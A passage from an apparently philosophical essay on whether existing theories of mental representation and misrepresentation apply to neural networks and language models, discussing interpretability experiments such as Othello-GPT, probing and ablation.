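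Poth and Schuster's claim fits the engineering definitions well. It also fits a complaint in the forum dialogue *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* that most research on the inner workings of networks does not deal with misrepresentation. But AI researchers do not all use the same concept of representation, as Baker and colleagues show with their three levels. The Othello experiments tested whether the network uses its board states and what happens when those states are false, which are questions about representation in the cognitive scientist's sense. If Poth and Schuster mean to include such work, their claim is too broad.

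### Contents that match no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière warn that familiar words may not fit a network's states, though all these accounts make it tempting to use them. Networks learn in unusual ways and succeed under unusual conditions, so their contents may be "partly or fully alien", even though people wrote the training data. A state might track something that matters for prediction or reward but that people have never had a reason to think about.

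Image classifiers provide some evidence. Barely visible changes to a picture can make a network classify a dog as a frog. Onoo and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ilyas and colleagues that attributed such errors to real features of the data. The network had learned patterns that people don't notice but that help it classify new pictures correctly. If an internal state represents one of these patterns, it may be correct about the altered picture even though the network's answer, "frog", is wrong.

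There can be no human concept for a content in a weak or a strong sense. In the weak sense, we have no word for the content but could define one. A mushroom classifier might respond whenever 0.6 times a mushroom's darkness plus 0.8 times the spacing of its gills exceeds 1. Mushroom pickers have no name for this condition, but anyone can check whether a mushroom meets it. In the strong sense, people could not grasp the content at all, and it is hard to see what could count as evidence that a network has a particular content of that kind.

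The standard account has no difficulty with the weak sense, because any condition that helps explain why training preserved a state can be its content. Interpretation-based accounts have more trouble, since interpreters have to state contents in their own language. They can add new terms, but if they also assume that the system thinks much as they do, they will tend to prefer familiar contents. For Egan, a gloss is meant to make a theory easier to understand, and unfamiliar terms would usually defeat that purpose. The mushroom condition could still appear among the correlations in her theory proper, where its inclusion would depend on how the classifier works rather than on anyone's convenience.

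In practice, it is hard to tell whether a state represents something unfamiliar or represents something familiar with errors. Suppose a state in an image classifier is active for 1,000 training pictures, of which 900 show bridges and 100 show ladders or scaffolding. The state might represent bridges and be wrong in 100 cases, or it might represent some property of crossed beams and be right in all of them. A researcher could switch the state off for the 100 pictures and measure the loss on them. If the loss falls, the state's responses to ladders and scaffolding were hindering the network, which supports counting them as errors. If the loss rises, those responses were helping, and "bridge" is probably too narrow a description of the state's content.

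## Whether new theories collapse into old ones or leave cognitive science

The test for the bridge state relies on the standard account, because it counts a response to scaffolding as an error if the response hurts the task that training rewarded. The reasoning behind Coelho Mollo's worry about new theories, in *Representational Explanation for Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, comes to five premises:

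1. Existing theories of representation do not apply to networks unchanged.
2. A theory built for networks relies either on causal-informational relations and selection or on something fundamentally different.
3. If it relies on those relations and on selection, it is a modified version of the standard account.
4. If it relies on something fundamentally different, it falls outside the explanatory practice of cognitive science.
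5. Outside that practice, researchers have less reason to trust the methods they borrowed from cognitive science.

If all five are true, a theory built for networks is either a modified old theory or a threat to the research that prompted it. Coelho Mollo describes these outcomes only as risks, and he urges philosophers to develop such theories anyway so that others can judge whether they are useful.

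### The practice that a new theory might leave

Researchers who study neural networks borrowed several methods from cognitive science. They test behaviour, model what each part of a system does, disable parts to see what fails (ablation), and record which inputs a part responds to (its stimulus-response profile).

Research on the fusiform face area, a region of the human brain, shows how attributing content connects these methods. As Baker and colleagues describe it, the region carries information about faces, damage to it impairs face recognition but spares other visual abilities, and electrical stimulation of it produces face-like experiences. If activity there represents that a face is present, we can explain why people usually recognise faces and why they sometimes see one in an electrical outlet. What the region responds to narrows down what it could represent, and the effects of damage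 show which successes depend on it.

Content also allows one explanation to cover many cases. Cameron Yetman's *Representation in large language models* borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that can reach a bird feeder by many routes. A muscle-by-muscle explanation would be different for each route. If the squirrel represents its goal and surroundings, the same explanation works for all of them.

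The practice therefore combines the claim that content explains success and error with the claim that ablation and response profiles are worth using because they help find the states that have content. According to premise 5, researchers who give up the first claim lose much of their reason to accept the second.

### Applying existing theories as they stand

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein make a detailed case against premise 1. They take five conditions from existing theories and argue that language models meet each one: a model's states carry information, cause its behaviour, take part in something like ordinary reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from selection.

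Their evidence includes the familiar work on Othello-GPT and Llama-2, and research on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which features for a rhyming word became active before the model wrote the line leading up to it. Other researchers trained networks on sequences from processes with hidden states. The networks' activation vectors formed the pattern that theory predicts for an ideal observer's beliefs about those states.

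As evidence of structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 the codes and names of 60 colours from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name colours from another part. Yetman reports that the right name was among its top three answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when the pairings were random. When the experimenters rotated the pairings, which changed every pair but kept the relations between colours, the score was 36 percent. The rotated pairs were probably not in the training data, so the model seems to have used the relations.

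One weakness of this case is that the evidence for the five conditions comes from different systems, while a theory that combines several conditions applies only where the same state meets all of them. The colour experiment tested GPT-3's answers, not its internal states, and nobody intervened on a state for red. Othello-GPT comes closest, but Goldstein and Levinstein doubt that tracking the board is enough for a model of the world, because the rules of Othello work like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others. They also mention evidence that the network relies partly on a large collection of narrow rules.

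The selection condition has a different problem. Goldstein and Levinstein say that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. They note that mutations are random while gradient descent is not, and reasonably think that this difference doesn't matter. But the pre-training loss measures how well a model predicts the next token. Millière and Buckner argue that this puts strong pressure on the model to track the grammatical roles of words, which is a function within language. So the existing theories may well apply to a state that tracks whether a subject is singular, but they leave open whether any state is about a city.

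Goldstein and Levinstein have a better answer to the complaint that a model is connected to the world only through text. Informational theories don't require a direct causal link between a state and what it represents. A falling barometer represents a coming storm even though neither causes the other; a drop in air pressure causes both. Suppose pressure drops on 20 percent of days, the barometer falls on exactly those days, and storms follow 70 percent of drops but only 5 percent of other days. A falling barometer then raises the probability of a storm from 18 percent to 70 percent.

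Premise 1 is therefore true of theories that accept only natural selection, but not of Shea's, which already allows for learning and indirect correlations. Shea's theory can apply to a network without modification and still imply that most of the network's states represent only text.

### When a change makes a new theory

Coelho Mollo thinks the existing theories would have to change in at least two ways, by accepting causal links that run entirely through human data and by accepting training in place of natural selection. He also requires that the resulting states, and what training selects for, concern the world and not just human representations of it. These further requirements do not change the theories, but a network must meet them for the theories to give its states content about the world.

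One way to tell a modified theory from a new one is to apply it to a system that the old theory already covers. If we count learning as selection, the frog's state still represents what it did before, for the same reason. Williams's deployment functions, which come from what people now use a system for, can give a different result. Suppose a laboratory uses frogs to detect pellets on a conveyor belt. The frog's state would then have the function of indicating pellets, so it would be correct when a pellet set it off, whereas on Millikan's and Shea's theories it would be incorrect.

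A theory based on deployment functions is therefore new, although it keeps causal-informational relations and a kind of function and gives up only selection. Premise 2 leaves out theories like this one, which keep one half of the standard account and replace the other.

Premise 3 resembles one side of an older argument about neural networks. In 1988 Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, in that anyone who can think that Jerry loves Paul can also think that Paul loves Jerry. They claimed that networks either cannot explain this or explain it only by implementing a classical system of symbols and rules. Millière (2024), in *Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning*, describes two replies. Human thought may be less systematic than the argument assumes, and networks may have structured but non-classical representations. A classical system keeps a role,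 such as "the one who loves", fully separate from whoever fills it, while in trained networks this separation is a matter of degree. Millière argues that if such a network still counts as a classical system, the classical theory has very little content.

Whether a new theory collapses into the standard account also depends on how broadly that account is defined. If it includes every theory that mentions information and function, it includes theories with conflicting answers about the frog, and saying that a new theory belongs to it is no criticism. If it requires natural selection, theories based on learning are already new. Even if a new theory turned out to be a modified standard account, it could still explain what a network's states represent and would lose only its claim to be new.

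### What the alternatives bring back

Structural theories replace correlation with correspondence, but they need an account of success to determine which correspondence matters. Williams's 2025 version takes that account from Shea, which reintroduces selection. Computational-role theories reintroduce information because they assume that a network's inputs already have content. They also need something like feedback to count a faulty network's answers as mistakes. Conceptual-role theories can avoid both selection and information, but then they do not determine which world the concepts are about.

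Interpretation-based theories depend less on selection. An interpreter who assumes that most of a system's beliefs are true relies on a match between those beliefs and the world. The interpreter may also use the system's history as evidence, but the history does not make the interpretation correct. Egan's view keeps correlations but replaces selection with researchers' interests.

Engineering accounts of representation keep the informational condition but drop the selection condition. Onoo and colleagues present recoverability as a way to make both informational and selection-based ideas measurable. It makes information measurable but not selection, because a signal can be perfectly recoverable from a vector that has no function.

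| Account | Information | Use | Possible misrepresentation | Determinate content | Identifiable vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | Yes: the state must be a sign of the condition | Yes: it must affect what the system does | Yes: it can occur without the condition | In part: flies and food both help explain the frog's success | Yes: content belongs to a particular state |
| Structural correspondence | Usually: a useful match is rarely an accident | Yes, if the system must exploit the match | Only with functions: a bad map of one town may fit another | Only with functions: many things share a structure | Yes: states and the relations between them |
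| Computational role | Assumed: the inputs already have content | Yes: interventions must have the predicted effects | Only if something favours an algorithm that fits imperfectly | In part: it settles that two things match, not what they are | Only with limits on recoding |
| Conceptual role | Not required: relations between concepts give meaning | Yes: the system reasons with its concepts | Unclear: bad inferences may be part of the role | No: many worlds fit the same relations | In principle: whichever states play the roles |
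| Best interpretation | Usually: most beliefs should be true | Yes: beliefs must make sense of behaviour | Yes: a false belief can be the best explanation | Only if one interpretation is best | Not from behaviour alone: different mechanisms can behave alike |
| Egan's gloss | Yes: correlations belong to the theory proper | Yes: the states take part in the computation | Only relative to the gloss | By choice: interests select the content | Yes: Egan is a realist about vehicles |
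| Recoverability | Yes: a readout must recover the signal | Not required: later layers may ignore it | Only relative to a chosen standard | By choice: researchers pick the readout | Yes, though many vectors can carry one signal |
| Deployment functions | Yes: the state must carry information for a current use | Yes: it must contribute to that use | Yes: it can fail the people who rely on it | In part: content varies with the user | Yes: the state that contributes |

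Most accounts that allow misrepresentation without letting the researcher set the standard of correctness rely on functions or something that plays the same role. The exception is interpretationism, which sets the standard by assuming that the system is mostly reasonable. Accounts can keep information more easily than selection, and almost all of them use it somewhere.

A theory could also be new by answering a different question, such as how a system first comes to have representations, which Wu thinks selection-based theories leave open. Such a theory might add to the standard account without competing with it.

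### Experiments without a theory of content

Premise 5 assumes that the borrowed methods depend on a theory of content. Suppose a language model gets 200 verbs wrong, and shifting one internal state corrects 120 of them without making any right answers wrong. An engineer then knows where to intervene, whichever theory of content is correct. The engineer needs a theory only to say that the state was false in those 120 cases.

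Yetman's method for finding representations requires a little more than this. On Yetman's account, a system's state R represents a feature z if:

1. R carries information about z;
2. the system can exploit that information;
3. exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to z, meaning behaviour that small changes in conditions do not disrupt;
4. R plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

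Yetman takes these conditions to be jointly sufficient, but does not say whether each is necessary or how content is determined. The main rival explanation is that the network uses a look-up table, which stores answers instead of working them out. Such a table has no answers for new cases, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 12. Success on new cases, such as the rotated colours, therefore counts against this explanation.

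Behaviour alone cannot settle the matter. A driver who finds a school from an unfamiliar starting point might have a map or a habit of taking every right turn. Yetman therefore turns to probes and interventions. Disabling a state may have no effect because a second state does the same job, just as a house struck by lightning during a kitchen fire would have burned down without the lightning. Researchers can check for this in a network by running the same input again with either state or both disabled.

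This method can show that a state stands in for something, but it is less good at showing what. To apply the third condition, we have to decide whether naming a capital is behaviour related to cities or to text about cities. Yetman allows z to be a feature of the world or of the input, and leaves open which kind of feature language models represent. A probe may also track something that merely accompanies z. In an experiment by Levinstein and Herrmann that Yetman discusses, probes distinguished true statements from false ones using the states of the language model LLaMA. Their accuracy fell sharply on negated versions of the statements, sometimes to below chance.

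Richmond argues that we can understand how representational explanation works without defining representation. One example is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device with gears that track the sun and moon. Researchers debate which astronomical relation a certain pin and slot represent. When they answer that the parts represent an irregularity in the moon's motion, they also describe how the parts move. Talking about representation lets them use the structure of the heavens as a model of the machine. Similarly, a neuroscientist can use the relation between a mouse's outward path and its shortest way home as a model of what the mouse's brain computes. Richmond is writing about brains, but the rules of Othello can serve as a model of Othello-GPT for the same reason.

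On this view, calling something a misrepresentation means that it departs from the process the model is meant to capture. Mineralogists similarly call a crystal imperfect when it departs from the ideal form. Researchers can usually ignore a departure caused by tiredness, but seeing faces in electrical outlets may reveal something about how people recognise faces. Selection makes it more likely that the environment will be a good model of a system, but Richmond thinks it is neither necessary nor sufficient for this. For example, engineers designed the governor that regulates a steam engine's speed, yet they can understand how it works with hardly any mention of its surroundings.

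If Richmond is right, the methods are trustworthy because they produce accurate models of causes, and premise 5 is false for most of these methods. But researchers' purposes then help determine what counts as an error, much as users' purposes do for deployment functions.

Some attributions of content are still better than others. Activity in a mouse's hippocampus correlates with both the mouse's location and the direction it is about to turn. The second correlation exists only because mice drift to one side before turning, so location makes the better model. But the method can't decide between rival contents that always occur together, as with the board in Othello and the moves that produced it.

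On Millière and Buckner's view, probes and interventions cannot distinguish a representation from a mere causal link without a theory of what a network's internal state is supposed to do. Williams and colleagues also expect theories of content to improve experiments, and they give Harding's tests as an example.

These positions are easier to reconcile if we separate the methods. Response profiles show what a state responds to, and ablation shows what depends on it. Researchers can use both results without deciding what the state represents. If Krakauer and Ramsey are right that nobody has found representations in neurons, then neuroscientists have long learned a great deal from ablation without finding any. Harding's correction test, however, requires a standard of correctness, so it would have no purpose if researchers gave up on content.

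### Whether cognitive science has one practice

Premise 4 assumes that there is a single practice that a theory could fall outside. On the Brains Blog, Lotem Elber-Dorozko and Devin Gouvêa defend the term "neuronal representation" against the charge that it is defective, and treat its ambiguity as a sign of science in progress.

The differences that Baker and colleagues describe support this defence. To build a brain-computer interface, for example, engineers need a signal from which they can decode an intended movement, but they do not have to show that the brain uses that signal or that the signal could be false. Researchers who want to explain why a hand grasps at empty air need to find a state that affected the movement as if an object were there. A theory of content without selection might be of little use to these researchers but cause no trouble for the engineers.

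Ambiguity does harm when researchers use evidence for one kind of claim to support another, as with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren do not object to moving from the engineering concept to the philosophical one, as long as researchers explain what the representation relation is and what fixes content. This explanation is even more necessary if Poth and Schuster are right that AI has its own concept of representation.

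So a theory can depart from the standard account without abandoning everything cognitive scientists do, though it may have to stop explaining failures by saying that an internal state was false.

### The same role, filled by a different relation

A theory could keep even that part if content explained success and error but something other than a history of selection determined the content. Shea's theory already allows two relations, correlation and structural correspondence, to play the same role in explanations. Deployment functions go further by replacing the history of selection. We can still explain a chatbot's wrong answer by saying that a state failed to match the world, and we would still use ablation and response profiles to find that state.

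Cognitive science also has cases in which a new use gives an old vehicle new content. Baker and colleagues mention the visual word form area, a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and that carries information about written words in people who can read. But the standard account can explain this change too, because learning to read is part of the area's history. A better test would be a network that people start using for a new purpose without retraining it. On the standard account, its contents stay the same, while deployment functions can change them on the first day of the new use.

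One problem with that flexibility is that deployment functions depend on what people want from a network, so the network's content derives partly from their minds. This hardly matters for explaining why a chatbot fails its users, but it rules the theory out as an account of how content could arise in a world without minds.

The other drawback is a loss of generality, which Yetman also sees in Harding's task-relative criteria. If content depends on use, a claim about what a state represents must specify the use, and evidence from one use may not apply to another. Researchers could reduce this problem by checking whether a state plays the same role across many uses. There is a stronger case for assigning general content to a latitude state that helps a model plan flights, compare climates and answer quiz questions than to one that helps only with quiz questions.
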